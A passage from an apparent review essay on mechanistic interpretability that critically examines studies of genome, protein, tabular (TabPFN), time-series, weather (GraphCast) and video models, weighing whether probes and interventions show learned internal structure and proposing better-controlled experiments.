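A fit of this form would have a high R², but the coefficient on 1/log K would be negative. Distortion would then rise toward 0.153 as the codebook grew, and no number of codes would bring it close to the continuous result. Even this curve fails for small codebooks, because it predicts less distortion with 32 codes than with 64, whereas Raju found the lowest distortion at 64.

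The rise may be real, and it fits the explanation about boundaries. But the transformer received and predicted the codes, so the sweep changed both the input and the target.

### Oscillators, genomes and proteins

Raju also compares small networks for physics with published models for biology. In the physics test, each of the three architectures received a series of damped oscillations that blended one trajectory into another in 100 steps. The internal vector moved an average distance of 65 per step in the transformer, 79 in the hybrid and 85 in the state-space model, a 1.3-fold range.

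In the biology test, Raju changed 121 letters in a stretch of the human gene BRCA1, one at a time, and measured how far the vectors of four genome models moved. The vectors of DNABERT-2, a transformer, moved about 3,000 times as far per change as those of Evo 2, a much larger hybrid. Raju attributes the contrast between 1.3 and 3,000 to tokenization.

But the tests differ in much more than tokenization. The physics networks had a few million parameters each and shared their training data, while the genome models range from under 8 million to 7 billion parameters and differed in their training. The physics test also used straight-line distance, whereas the biology test used cosine distance. For a small angle θ, cosine distance is about θ²/2, so a 3,000-fold gap in cosine distance corresponds to only about a 55-fold gap in angle.

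Averaging could account for much of the remaining gap. Evo 2's vector is an average over 8,192 positions, while DNABERT-2's is an average over at most 512 tokens. If a mutation changed the activations at only one position, Evo 2's average would dilute the change 16 times as much, and squaring would turn that into a 256-fold gap. This is a rough guide because mutations can affect many positions, but a large gap could arise even if tokenization had no effect.

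The physics networks may not have been continuous. According to the main text, they had value targets, but according to the appendix, they had binned inputs and a cross-entropy loss. If the appendix is right, the 1.3-fold range also comes from networks with tokens as both inputs and outputs. DNA has no continuous version to compare with, since nothing lies between the letters A and C.

#### Reading the other strand

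Another test of Evo 2 has better controls. The two strands of DNA carry the same information, and reversing one strand and swapping A with T and C with G gives the other. Raju measured the distances between Evo 2's vectors for thousands of sequences, then did the same for their opposite strands. If the model treats the strands alike, the two sets of distances should agree.

| Sequences | Correlation between the two sets of distances |
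|---|---|
| Human DNA | 0.873 |
| Human DNA, shuffled with each sequence's counts of adjacent letter pairs kept | 0.858 |
| Artificial DNA with the average pair frequencies of human DNA | 0.167 |
| Random letters | 0.139 |

Shuffling destroys genes and other long patterns but barely lowers the score. Raju concludes that Evo 2's vectors work like counts of short subsequences, and that the model has not learned the symmetry between strands.

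The shuffled sequences show that a high score doesn't require knowledge of genes. The claim about Evo 2 as a whole is harder to support. Averaging over all positions discards much of the information about order, so the result is mainly about averaged vectors. Random sequences also have nearly identical compositions, so the distances between them differ little, and small changes can reorder their ranking even in a model that treats the strands fairly similarly. Other researchers have found interpretable features in the activations of genome and protein models, which averaging could easily hide.

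#### Larger protein models

Raju ran similar tests on ESM-2, a family of protein models that receive one token per amino acid. Raju replaced 1% of the amino acids in artificial proteins and compared the distances between proteins before and after. The correlation was 0.96 in the smallest model (8 million parameters), 0.73 in the 3-billion-parameter model, and 0.81 in the largest (15 billion). Raju attributes the rise in the largest model to the whole representation drifting together.

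The encoding alone can't explain the trend, because all six models in the family use the same tokens. Greater sensitivity also isn't necessarily a fault. Replacing a single amino acid can disable a protein, so a better model might well respond more strongly to some replacements.

### Stable geometry and interpretable computation

Low distortion also does not make a model's computation interpretable. Raju gives the example of ProtMamba, a protein model with low distortion. Probes on its vectors could not distinguish human proteins from bacterial ones better than chance. Its representation was stable but did not contain the information the probes were meant to detect.

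A test that rewards small movements can also penalize a computation that researchers understand in detail. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed, changing a number from 8 to 9 moves it 44.6 degrees around the circle with frequency 14. The network's computation needs large movements like this to distinguish neighboring answers.

Raju's comparison of output heads therefore shows that the target affects how sensitive a representation is to noise. It does not establish whether either network computed anything like a law of motion.

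### Where language models separate one-digit and two-digit numbers

Even in a network that receives only tokens, it can be hard to tell whether a pattern comes from the encoding. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured the distances between the activations for different numbers in six language models. The distances roughly followed the difference between the numbers' logarithms, but the activations for numbers on opposite sides of 10 or 100 were farther apart than this rule predicts.

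Adding a fixed extra distance for pairs that cross the boundary improved the fit in every layer of the main analysis, in all six models. The correlation rose by 0.02 to 0.09 for the boundary at 10 and by 0.16 to 0.48 for the one at 100. An imaginary boundary at 15 made the fit worse, and one at 150 improved it by at most 0.04. A boundary between hot and cold temperatures also made the fit worse, so a familiar distinction in meaning was not enough to produce the effect.

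Cacioli attributes the warping to the format of the input. In four of the models, two-digit numbers take more tokens than one-digit numbers. But the warping also appears in the two versions of Llama 3, where 9 and 10 are each a single token. Cacioli infers that the change from one character to two is enough to cause the warping.

But Llama receives one arbitrary symbol for 9 and another for 10, rather than their characters, so nothing in the input encoding marks 10 as longer. The same holds at 100, because Llama 3 has a token for every integer up to 999. The correlation still rose by about 0.3 there in both versions. In Llama, the boundary must therefore come from training, perhaps because writers use numbers of different lengths in different ways. The other four models could have learned it in the same way. Their tokens also serve as prediction targets, so the split into digits could affect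 them as input or as target.

Cacioli also tested whether the pattern affects the output of one version of Llama. Pushing the activations along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers changed the model's confidence about which of two numbers was larger. The change was 0.62 at layer 5 but only 0.02 at layer 16, where the warping is much stronger. Random pushes had far smaller effects at both layers. The strength of the warping was therefore a poor guide to where the model uses it.

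### Changing the target while the inputs stay numerical

The experiments so far varied the target in networks that received tokens. *Regression as Classification* (2022), a theoretical study of networks that receive a single number, compares value targets with class targets and analyzes how the choice affects the features a network learns. One of its proofs splits a classification task into several curve-fitting tasks, one per class. Each curve must equal 1 at the points in its class and 0 at the others.

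A network trained to output a value could learn different features from one trained to output a class. If the inputs 1 to 5 have the values 1 to 5, a straight line fits them, so the network needs no bends. The curve for class 3 has to pass through 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, which takes several bends if the network builds curves from straight pieces. Classification doesn't strictly require these bends, since the straight-line scores described earlier also pick the right class, but training encourages them if the scores have to approach 0 and 1.

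Research on navigation provides a larger example. Grid cells are neurons that fire when an animal is at any of a set of places that form a regular triangular grid. Several research groups had reported that similar units emerge in networks trained on path integration, which means tracking position from one's own movements. These networks receive continuous velocities as input. Their target can be a pair of coordinates or the activity of many simulated cells that each respond to a particular place.

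Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, dispute the claim that grid-like units arise naturally when networks learn to track position. Almost all the networks they trained learned the task, but very few developed grid-like units, and those few had target codes that the researchers had deliberately chosen and fine-tuned to produce them. The researchers found that even these units lacked key properties of real grid cells.

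The target code can therefore determine whether a well-known internal pattern, such as a grid, appears, even when the input is continuous. Anyone who finds such a pattern should check both the target and the raw inputs as possible sources. A network that tracks its position accurately has to carry that position forward in some form, which may look nothing like a grid, so the absence of a grid is not evidence that the network has no structure.

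### The experiment that would separate the causes

To separate the effect of the input encoding from that of the output target, researchers would have to train four networks on the same task, one for each combination of discrete or continuous inputs with a class or value target, and inspect them with the same tools. Each combination already has some results, but they come from different tasks.

| Input | Class target | Value target |
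|---|---|---|
| Discrete | Modular addition: Nanda and colleagues found circles and confirmed that the output depends on them | Lorenz trajectories: Raju measured sensitivity to noise, but not what the network computes |
| Continuous | Spin grids: Manning-Coe and colleagues found the energy, but did not intervene on it | Orbits: Liu and colleagues read force and ellipses, but did not intervene on them |

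Kam and colleagues' learned tables are also a case of discrete inputs with value targets, since their networks had to output a point on a circle. The tables are stronger evidence of learned structure than a noise test, but the fixed powers in those networks tightly limited what they could learn, so the result may not apply to ordinary networks.

The orbit task with two past positions would suit the full experiment, because the next position depends directly on the force. Two of the four networks would receive positions as bins and two as real numbers. Within each pair, one would predict the next bin and the other the next coordinates. The network that uses bins for both input and output would need a separate table for each, unlike the original orbit network. The coordinate targets should be the centers of the bins, so that they are no more precise than the bin targets. All four networks should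 train on equally noisy positions.

The researchers would then probe each network for the force, compare the scores with those of untrained networks, and swap the force to see whether the predicted position moves by the right amount. If the input encoding is responsible for the difference, the two networks with continuous inputs should resemble each other whatever their targets. If the target is responsible, the two networks with value targets should resemble each other whatever their inputs. Order at either the input or the output may also be enough, and then only the network with bins at both ends would differ from the other three.

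Raju's results with binned inputs fit the last two possibilities, since a value target made the representations more stable in each architecture where the paper gives a direct comparison. Results from the network with continuous inputs and a class target would distinguish the two. That network should resemble the fully tokenized one if the target is responsible, and the fully continuous one if order in either the input or the target is enough.

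## What tabular models compute from columns of numbers

A table of patients or loan applicants usually mixes continuous inputs, such as age and income, with discrete ones, such as occupation. An ordinary network trains on one table and stores the function it learns in its weights. A tabular foundation model trains on many tables, and then must infer a new function from the example rows of each table it receives, without changing its weights.

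### How a table enters a network

The simplest way to encode a numeric column is to subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation. If the average age in a table is 40 and the standard deviation is 10, an age of 50 enters as 1. For a category, the network can look up a learned vector, as a language model does for a token. Richman, Scognamiglio and Wüthrich (2025), in *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks*, turn numbers into vectors too, by passing each number x through a small network that belongs to its column:

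vector for x = W₂ tanh(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

As with tokens and scalars, training can change the vector for one occupation without affecting the others, but it moves the vectors for ages 50 and 51 together.

Earlier tabular models mostly represented numeric columns as scalars or simple linear maps of them. *On Embeddings for Numerical Features in Tabular Deep Learning* (Gorishniy, Rubachev and Babenko, 2022) proposed two richer encodings. The table compares them with older ones for an age of 50, using four bins with edges at 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80.

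| Code | What the network receives for 50 |
|---|---|
| Scaled number | 1 |
| Ordinary bin | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Piecewise linear | (1, 1, 0.5, 0) |
| Periodic | sin(2πc × 50) and cos(2πc × 50) for several learned values of c |

The piecewise linear code fills every bin below the value and part of the bin that contains it. An age of 51 becomes (1, 1, 0.55, 0), so the code keeps both the order of the ages and their exact values, unlike ordinary binning. A single layer of weights can turn this code into any curve made of four connected straight pieces, but it can only turn the scaled number into a straight line.

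On a dataset of California house prices, an ordinary network's error fell from 0.495 with scaled numbers to 0.447 with the piecewise linear code. The periodic code followed by a small layer reduced the error only to 0.467, but it did better than the piecewise linear code on average over eleven datasets. The piecewise linear code adds no information about the value, so the gain must come from making the function easier to learn. Gorishniy and colleagues do not establish exactly how the code does this.

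Current pretrained models often use simpler encodings. In Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), the model groups each column with two others and uses a learned linear map to convert the three rescaled numbers into a vector. Some of its rescaling methods replace each value with its rank in the column, which can space incomes of 20,000, 30,000 and 1,000,000 evenly.

Categories are harder for a pretrained model. It can't use a fixed vector for a category like "plumber", because the next table may have different categories, such as plant species. TabPFN v2, an earlier version of the same model, first converts categories into numbers, which can give them a meaningless order.

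### How TabPFN makes a prediction

TabPFN learns from synthetic tables. A program makes each table by generating a random graph of causes and effects among variables. It fills the variables that have no causes with random noise and calculates the others from their causes, using randomly chosen functions. It then picks some variables as columns and one as the target. The model receives the table with the targets of some rows hidden and is trained to predict them.

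The target may rise with the first column in one table and fall with it in the next, so the weights have to store a method for working out from a table's examples how the target depends on the columns. *TabPFN: One Model to Rule Them All?* (2025) explains this method as approximate Bayesian inference, in which the prediction averages over the functions that could have produced the examples, weighted by their plausibility.

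In versions 2 and 2.5, each small group of cells in a row becomes a token, and so does the row's label. The row to be predicted has a placeholder for its label. Each layer applies attention twice. Attention across columns mixes the tokens within a row, which lets the model combine two measurements of the same patient. Attention across rows brings in information from other patients, including their labels. After the last layer, a readout turns the placeholder's vector into a prediction.

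| Version | Largest tables Prior Labs lists for top performance | What attention compares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 rows | Whole rows |
| 2 | 10,000 rows | Cells, across rows and across columns |
| 2.5 and 2.6 | 100,000 rows | Cells, across rows and across columns |
| 3 | 1,000,000 rows, with up to 200 columns | Cells first, then whole rows compressed into single vectors |

Most research on TabPFN's internals covers versions 2 and 2.5, so its findings may not apply to version 3.

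### Products and coefficients inside TabPFN

In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) tested TabPFN version 2 on tables whose formulas they knew. In one table, the target was z = a·b + c. They gave the model example rows, ran it on further rows and trained linear probes on its activations.

The product a·b was highly readable in the middle layers, with a sharp rise at layer 6, and became less readable toward the end. The answer z was readable from about layer 5, in the token that holds the placeholder. But the model's own readout, when applied to earlier layers, produced the right answer only from about layer 7 or 8. The answer seems to be present for several layers before it is in the form that the readout needs.

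If a and b vary independently around zero, no function of a plus a function of b can explain any of the variance in a·b. Since the product is readable in the model, the model must have combined the two columns. The product therefore meets the first condition for learned structure, that it was not already readable in the input.

Gupta, Sethi and Kumar go further and conclude that the model follows the order of operations, multiplying first and then adding c, but the probes don't establish this. The researchers found that c is also readable in the answer token from about layer 5. A linear probe that can read both c and the answer z can get the product by subtraction, since a·b = z − c, even if the network never used the product as a separate step. The timing doesn't show that multiplication comes first either, because the answer becomes readable no later than the product.

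Researchers also probed the model's activations for the coefficients α and β, using tables generated by z = αx + βy. When they ran the model separately on many tables and pooled the activations, the probes performed poorly even on their training data. They then merged the tables into one and added a switch column, whose value identified which pair of coefficients generated each row. Probes on this single table scored well, even though they did not receive the switch column's token.

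The second result may not show that the model estimates coefficients. Attention across columns can copy the switch value into the other tokens. If a switch value of 3 always goes with α = 2, a probe can learn to output 2 whenever it detects a 3, whether or not the model has estimated α. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar themselves think the probes probably recognized individual datasets in this way. Testing the probes on coefficient pairs absent from their training data would help show whether the model estimates the coefficients.

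The failure across separate tables is also hard to interpret. The probe's input was one long vector that joined the activations of all the rows. With 100 rows, three tokens per row and 192 numbers per token, a linear probe would have 57,600 weights for each coefficient. It could fit a smaller number of tables almost perfectly, whatever the activations represented, so poor accuracy on training data could come from a problem with fitting the probe. The result is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the model has no universal code for coefficients.

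Their argument that the codes are linear has a similar problem. They took the lower scores of probes with more hidden layers as a sign of linear coding. But a larger probe can represent the same linear rule, so a lower score suggests that it overfitted or trained badly. The linear probe's high score is the evidence for linear coding.

### Whether the layers do different things

These models often compute an answer several layers before the last one. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, studied six pretrained tabular models on 49 classification datasets. They trained a separate readout for each layer and found that early layers already supported good predictions, often well before the layers where the original readout worked. Skipping an early layer usually did the most damage. When they skipped a middle or late layer, the layers after it largely compensated.

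They then trained three small models with a design like TabPFN v2. One had six layers, another had one layer, and the last applied a single layer up to six times in a row. The one-layer model did clearly worse than the other two, while the repeated-layer model almost matched the six-layer model with about a fifth of the weights. The six-layer model therefore seems to use much of its depth to refine an answer by repeating similar steps.

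This could make inspection easier, because there may be fewer distinct mechanisms to understand. But equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that the repeated layer and the six separate ones compute the same things. Balef and colleagues also did not test looping in a full-sized model.

### Removing and replacing attention heads

In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used interventions to find which parts of TabPFN-2.5 matter for known formulas. The version they studied has 18 layers, each with three attention heads that mix columns. They tested it on y = a·b + c and on a harder task in which y is the square of the sum of 50 columns.

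Head 2 mattered most on both tasks. On the first task, removing it at layer 0 changed the prediction by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times as much as removing any other head at any layer. On the second task, its largest effect was 0.074, at layer 16. Atharva Gupta and colleagues tentatively suggest that the computation moves to later layers on harder tasks. However, removing head 2 at layer 0 still had an effect of 0.066 on the second task, so the apparent move depends on a difference of only 0.008 between two peaks.

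Attention patterns alone can mislead. For example, at layer 0, head 0's attention was as concentrated on a few tokens as head 2's, but removing head 0 from that layer had almost no effect.

Some of the other interventions are less informative than they appear. Replacing all the activations at any layer with those from a clean run restored the prediction completely, as it would in any such network, because everything after that layer depends only on those activations. Atharva Gupta and colleagues take the result as consistent with a widely distributed representation, but it would be the same if the representation were not widely distributed.

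They also replaced individual tokens, which they labeled a, b, c and the target, and found that the token for c hardly mattered. These labels are doubtful because the preprocessing adds a transformed copy of each of the three columns and one identifying column, then puts the seven columns into groups of three. A full group can't contain only a and its copy, so the tokens don't correspond neatly to a, b and c. The token labeled c might have held the identifying column.

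Finally, they tried to steer the model. They averaged the difference between its activations with b present and with b set to zero, then added this average to the activations for new rows. This had almost no effect, which they attribute to the model working out each task afresh from its examples.

A simpler explanation for the failed steering is that the same vector can't supply a different product for every row. Restoring a·b means raising the prediction when a and b have the same sign and lowering it when their signs differ. Averaging over positive and negative values of b also cancels much of the difference. The failure is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a stable internal code for the product.

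### A vote among example rows

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete causal account, based on real datasets. It found that TabPFN v2 classifies a row roughly by taking a weighted vote among the example rows, with weights that come from the attention across rows at layer 9. If three example patients get weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the first two are ill, the new patient's predicted chance of being ill is 90%.

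On 49 datasets, the vote's probabilities had an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's. The vote alone was right 80.4% of the time, compared with 85.4% for the full model. When Biloš and colleagues made the attention weights at layer 9 equal, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, the same as always choosing the most common class. The explanation predicts this result, because an equal vote would favor the most common class.

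That comes close to refuting the claim that models with continuous inputs need no interpretable internal structure. The attention weights describe which examples the model treats as similar, and the prediction depends on them. But equalizing the weights is a crude intervention, and other kinds of damage might also leave the model guessing the most common class. A more specific test would be to move the attention to rows with a chosen label and check whether the prediction changes to that label.

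TabICLv2, another model, compresses each row into one vector and reaches similar accuracy with a different rule. Biloš and colleagues averaged its final vectors for the examples in each class and assigned each new row to the class with the nearest average. This rule was 85.4% accurate, compared with 86.4% for the full model. When they swapped the rules between the two models, accuracy fell by 33 points for TabPFN v2 and 40 points for TabICLv2. An overseer who understood one of these models could therefore be badly wrong about the other, even though both receive numeric columns as numbers.

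Both models also rely on the distances between input values. When Biloš and colleagues replaced every value with its rank in its column, accuracy fell by about 8 points for TabPFN v2 and 10 for TabICLv2, with wide variation between datasets. Mitra, a model that first converts columns to quantiles, lost only 0.4 points. Ranking preserves the order of the values, so the first two models must use more than order.

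Prior Labs has since built a vote into TabPFN-3, which classifies by taking an attention-weighted average of the example labels. This final step is open to inspection, but how the model computes the weights is harder to interpret.

### Whether labels change what counts as similar

A weighted vote resembles a kernel method, except that a kernel method computes the similarity of two rows without using the labels. If tabular models worked like kernel methods, they could predict well with a fixed similarity measure and would have less need to represent what kind of function the table contains.

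In *The Standardization Trap*, Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan (2026) tested whether one label changes the influence of another in five pretrained models, including TabPFN-3. In their example, the labels are house prices. A fixed-weight model might average the prices of nearby houses using weights based only on location and size. Another model might give less weight to an unusually high price, unless other houses nearby were also expensive.

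The obvious test is to measure the influence of each label with a derivative, then check whether it changes when another label changes. The trap is that the software standardizes the labels before the network receives them, so their mean is always zero and their sum of squares is always the same number, r². Consider this function of the labels y:

b + a₁y₁ + … + aₙyₙ + q(y₁² + … + yₙ² − r²)

The last term is zero for every set of labels the network can receive, so the predictions follow fixed weights. But the derivatives include the last term, so someone relying on them would wrongly conclude that the weights depend on the labels.

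Nguyen and colleagues therefore devised measures that depend only on predictions for standardized labels. They also excluded the effects of a model transforming each label separately, for instance by limiting extreme values. On average, 63% of the remaining curvature could come only from labels affecting one another's influence. This share was between 23% and 92% in every combination of model and dataset. In a comparison on two datasets, it was at least 29% for every prediction by a trained model and at most 3.4% in untrained copies.

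These models have therefore learned to adjust the weights to the labels. They may use all the labels to infer what kind of function produced the table, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that other computations could have the same effect. The adjustment may be small in practice. When the researchers redrew the labels from the same task, a formula with fixed weights still explained a median of 72% of the variation in the predictions.

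### Physical equations without physical laws

If a pretrained model infers functions from tables, it might recognize a physical law in the numbers. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues, 2026) tested four pretrained models on data from 316 physical equations. These generally beat six methods that trained on each table separately. TabPFN-3 came first in nearly every comparison, even against tuned versions of the other methods.

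They then checked whether the models took advantage of physical units. The period of a pendulum's small swings depends on its length and on gravity, and the only way to combine these into a time is

period = constant × √(length / gravity)

A model that used the units would only have to find one constant, even though the table has two input columns. In general, units reduce the variables in a law to a smaller number of independent quantities. The models' errors tracked the number of columns instead, and for most models the number of independent quantities explained little beyond that. TabPFN-3 had its largest lead on equations that units determine up to a constant, but these are all simple power laws, which may be easier for other reasons.

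The models received only numbers, without units. Units could have helped them only if their training had taught them to favor formulas that make physical sense, but according to Tenachi and colleagues, none of the four had trained on a physical law.

All four models also failed to continue a simple oscillation. Tenachi and colleagues gave them 200 noiseless points from a fading oscillation and asked for predictions at later times, but the predictions leveled off within about half a period. TabPFN-3 was trained on tasks designed to teach extrapolation, and Prior Labs reports a simple example in which it succeeds, so the ability may be limited to certain kinds of function.

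This audit tested the models' predictions but did not look inside the models. Like the planetary networks, they could predict accurately within the range of the data without a general law. Their failures outside that range suggest that they were not using the true equation, but do not show what they represented instead.

### Searching for concepts

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) looks for single neurons in TabPFN that respond to medical concepts, using diagnosis codes from hospital data. Most neurons were not selective for any code. A few were moderately selective, including one in layer 8 that may respond to signs of a chest injury from a transport accident. The evidence is correlational, and a search over many neurons and codes will produce some matches by chance.

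Sparse autoencoders might find concepts that are spread over many neurons. In *XNNTab*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) built one into an ordinary tabular network, gave its features human-readable meanings and used them for the predictions. The network performed about as well as ones that are harder to interpret. No one appears to have published a similar analysis of a TabPFN-type model. That might be harder, because the first column can be blood pressure in one table and rent in the next, so a feature with a clear meaning for one table may mean something else for another.

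### One table or many

A network trained on a single table can fit a smooth function directly. Richman and colleagues designed an insurance network that gives each pair of columns a score between 0 and 1, adds the scores using learned weights, and transforms the total. An analyst can plot the score for any pair, such as a driver's age and region, to see how they interact. The network is interpretable because its designers allowed only pairs of columns to interact, and it doesn't need to form any further concepts.

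A pretrained model has to work out which function fits the examples before it can apply it, so its activations have to carry information about that function. An ordinary network has already learned its function by the end of training. It is reasonable to think that the pretrained model therefore needs more internal structure, though this has not been established. The finding that labels change one another's influence supports this interpretation, especially since the effect is much weaker in untrained copies.

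Other evidence suggests that the extra structure may be fairly simple. A vote or a set of class averages reproduces much of what two of the models do, and in a small model, repeating one layer worked about as well as using six separate layers. It is also unclear whether single-table networks have less structure, because researchers have not inspected both kinds of network on the same table with the same tools.

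Prior Labs provides a way to distill TabPFN-3 into an ordinary network for one table, which makes such a comparison possible. The distilled network keeps most of the accuracy on that table, so the two networks compute nearly the same function, but only TabPFN-3 has to infer it from examples. For z = a·b + c, researchers could swap the represented value of a·b in both networks and check whether the predictions change by the right amount. If the swap worked in both, fitting a single smooth function would be enough to produce a representation of the product. If it worked only in TabPFN-3, the need to infer the function would be a more likely cause.

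## Structure found in models of time series, images, physics and biology

Time-series models predict how a series of measurements, such as hourly temperatures, will continue. They are useful for comparing input encodings because some large pretrained models use discrete inputs and others use continuous inputs for the same task. *Chronicle* (2026) describes the two main designs. Chronos rescales each value and assigns it to a bin, while models such as TimesFM receive patches, which are short runs of consecutive real values.

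### Trends and cycles in time-series models

In *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024) steered Chronos, which receives discrete tokens, and MOMENT, which receives continuous patches. They ran both models on synthetic sine waves and straight lines, and took the median activations for each group at every layer and position. They then subtracted the line medians from the wave medians. Adding this difference to a model's activations while it processed a flat series made the output periodic. Other differences produced a rising trend, or a trend and a cycle together. The method worked on both models, although for Chronos the difference had to be scaled down to about a tenth.

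This is fairly weak evidence that the models represent periodicity as a separate concept. Taking the activations for a flat series, subtracting those for a typical line and adding those for a typical wave gives something close to the activations for a wave. Wiliński and colleagues did this at every layer and position, which nearly replaced the model's whole internal state. Almost any network would then produce something like a wave. Steering a single position did not have the intended effect. The two models also differ in architecture and training task, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the encoding.

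Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, tested whether forecasts respond correctly when the input itself changes. They generated pairs of series that had the same noise but differed in one property, such as slope or frequency. For nine pretrained models, they measured how well a linear probe could recover the property and compared how much the forecast changed with how much it should have.

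Of the 63 combinations of model and property, 42 had a probe score above 0.95, where 1 matches a reference that knows the formula behind the series. But the median forecast response was only 0.46. If one series rises by 0.1 more per step than another, the gap between them should grow by 2 over the next 20 steps. With a response of 0.46, the gap between the forecasts grows by only 0.92. When the slope changed, three of the models moved their forecasts in the wrong direction.

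Yang and colleagues could produce the correct change in the forecast by editing the activations directly, so the later layers were able to respond. But changing the input often moved the activations in a different direction from the one that would have worked. As with the conserved quantities that Liao and Cao swapped, a probe could read a property that influenced the prediction much less than the probe's score suggested.

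Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, trained sparse autoencoders at six points in a version of Chronos with 4,096 bins to find individual features, then removed 392 features one at a time. Every removal made the forecasts worse, and Mishra concludes that the model uses every feature tested.

Many of these results may come from the way Mishra removed features. To remove a feature, Mishra replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, minus that feature. The reconstruction is imperfect, so the replacement alone could do roughly the same damage each time. In one run on the last encoder layer, Mishra removed 200 features one at a time, and almost every removal raised the error by about 2.37, although 200 different features are unlikely to matter equally. Removing more features together, up to all 200, barely changed the error further, which also fits this explanation.

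In a middle layer, however, the most important feature raised the error by 38.6, about 30 times the median for that layer. A constant reconstruction error can't explain such a large difference, so the model probably relies on some of these features. Mishra does not report what that feature responds to. Many of the labeled features in the same layer respond to sudden jumps in level. But across all six points, 83% of the features matched none of the ten patterns Mishra tested for.

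### A cyclone feature in a weather model

The best causal evidence from a large model with continuous inputs comes from GraphCast, DeepMind's weather model. It takes two successive states of the atmosphere as real-valued fields, such as wind and temperature, and predicts the state six hours later in the same form. Internally, it keeps a vector of 512 numbers for each of 40,962 points around the globe.

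MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained a sparse autoencoder on these vectors at a middle layer. It had 4,096 features, of which at most 32 could be active at any point. One feature closely followed tropical cyclones. Its F1 score for detecting them was 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. The F1 score penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

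MacMillan and Ouellette then multiplied this feature by a fixed factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, which struck the United States in 2021. Larger factors produced stronger winds and lower pressure, and smaller factors produced a weaker storm. The storm kept roughly the same path and still died out over land, except that the largest factor made it grow without limit. The other cyclones they tested responded similarly. Unlike Mishra, they added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back into the activations, so this error can't account for the effect.

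MacMillan and Ouellette also checked whether the altered storms made physical sense. Around the eye of a hurricane, the inward force from the pressure gradient roughly balances the centrifugal force and the Coriolis force, which comes from the Earth's rotation. The pressure field therefore determines how fast the wind should blow. When they changed the feature moderately, the predicted winds stayed close to the speeds calculated from the predicted pressure. They point out that later layers may have corrected a disturbed state, so this result does not prove that the feature contains a full concept of a hurricane.

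This experiment comes closer to refuting the strong form of the claim than the orbit experiments did. GraphCast has continuous inputs and targets, and changing one internal feature altered the output as predicted. It is less clear whether the feature meets the other condition for learned structure, that the input did not already contain it in readable form. Cyclones have low pressure and rotating winds, and a linear readout can calculate local rotation from the differences between neighboring wind values. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that such a feature may only detect strong rotation. Testing a linear probe on the raw weather fields would help settle this.

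The study compared GraphCast with an untrained copy. The copy's features mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, though they also had daily and seasonal cycles because the weather has them. The trained model's features appeared to match weather patterns much better. This suggests that training contributed to the structure, although the comparison was visual and did not examine the cyclone feature separately.

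Two other features followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast neither receives nor predicts. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers the ice from its effects on the atmosphere, but acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. A feature that followed only the polar seasons would also rise and fall with the ice. Checking the features in years with unusually little ice for the season would help distinguish the two explanations.

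Researchers have started similar work on models of fluids and other materials. *Physics Steering* (2025) describes a method for steering Walrus, a general physics model, using the difference between its activations in two contrasting simulations. *Sparse probes and murky physics* (2026) is a case study of the difficulties of interpreting such a model.

### Codes and motion in video models

Video models receive the brightness of each pixel as a number. V-JEPA 2 learns by predicting its own internal representation of hidden parts of a clip. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu Hung Ming, 2026) converted this representation into discrete codes. A small added network assigned each of a video's 1,568 vectors to one of eight codes, and the most common code became the label for the whole video.

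The study used 48 videos of five activities, including archery, bowling and marching. Code 5 was the most common for every activity, so the reported differences depend on a few exceptions. For example, all the archery videos received code 5, while about 90% of the bowling videos did and the other 10% received code 4. There were at most ten videos per activity, so that 10% is a single video.

Liu Hung Ming reports a p-value of 0.00012 for this difference, but a difference of one video out of ten is no evidence of a real one. The test gives that value if each video is counted 16 times, and 16 frames were sampled from each video. The largest difference, between archery and marching, comes from about three videos out of ten. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

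The codes also come from the added network, which would divide any set of vectors into discrete groups, so they aren't evidence that V-JEPA 2 represents physical concepts as symbols. Liu Hung Ming argues that any structure in the codes must come from V-JEPA 2's training, because the model stayed frozen. But the activities also differ in their backgrounds, and even an untrained network might preserve such differences. The study did not test whether changing a code would affect V-JEPA 2's predictions.

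*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) reports an intervention on video diffusion models, which generate videos by gradually removing noise. The researchers pushed a model's activations in a direction associated with rightward motion and checked whether a ball in the video changed course. It did when the direction had a separate vector for each position in the video, but not when they pooled these vectors into one. If the intervention relied on a general representation of rightward motion, shared by all positions, the pooled vector should have worked too. The intervention may therefore work by imposing the layout of a scene in which a ball moves right, much as Wiliński and colleagues may have imposed the activations for a wave.

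### Features in protein and genome models

Protein and genome models receive tokens. These don't show which amino acids are chemically similar, so a protein model has to learn this from the sequences. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2025) and Gujral and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find biologically interpretable features in protein models. Guan, He and Zhang (2025) found interpretable structure in small gene models.

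MacMillan and Ouellette describe the protein research as showing that the models both learn and use biological concepts. These two claims need different evidence. As *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out, a feature's activations alone do not establish that it contributes to the output. Suppose a feature is active wherever a protein binds zinc. That match is only correlational evidence that the model uses the feature. An experimenter could test this by strengthening the feature and checking whether the model becomes more likely to predict amino acids that bind zinc.

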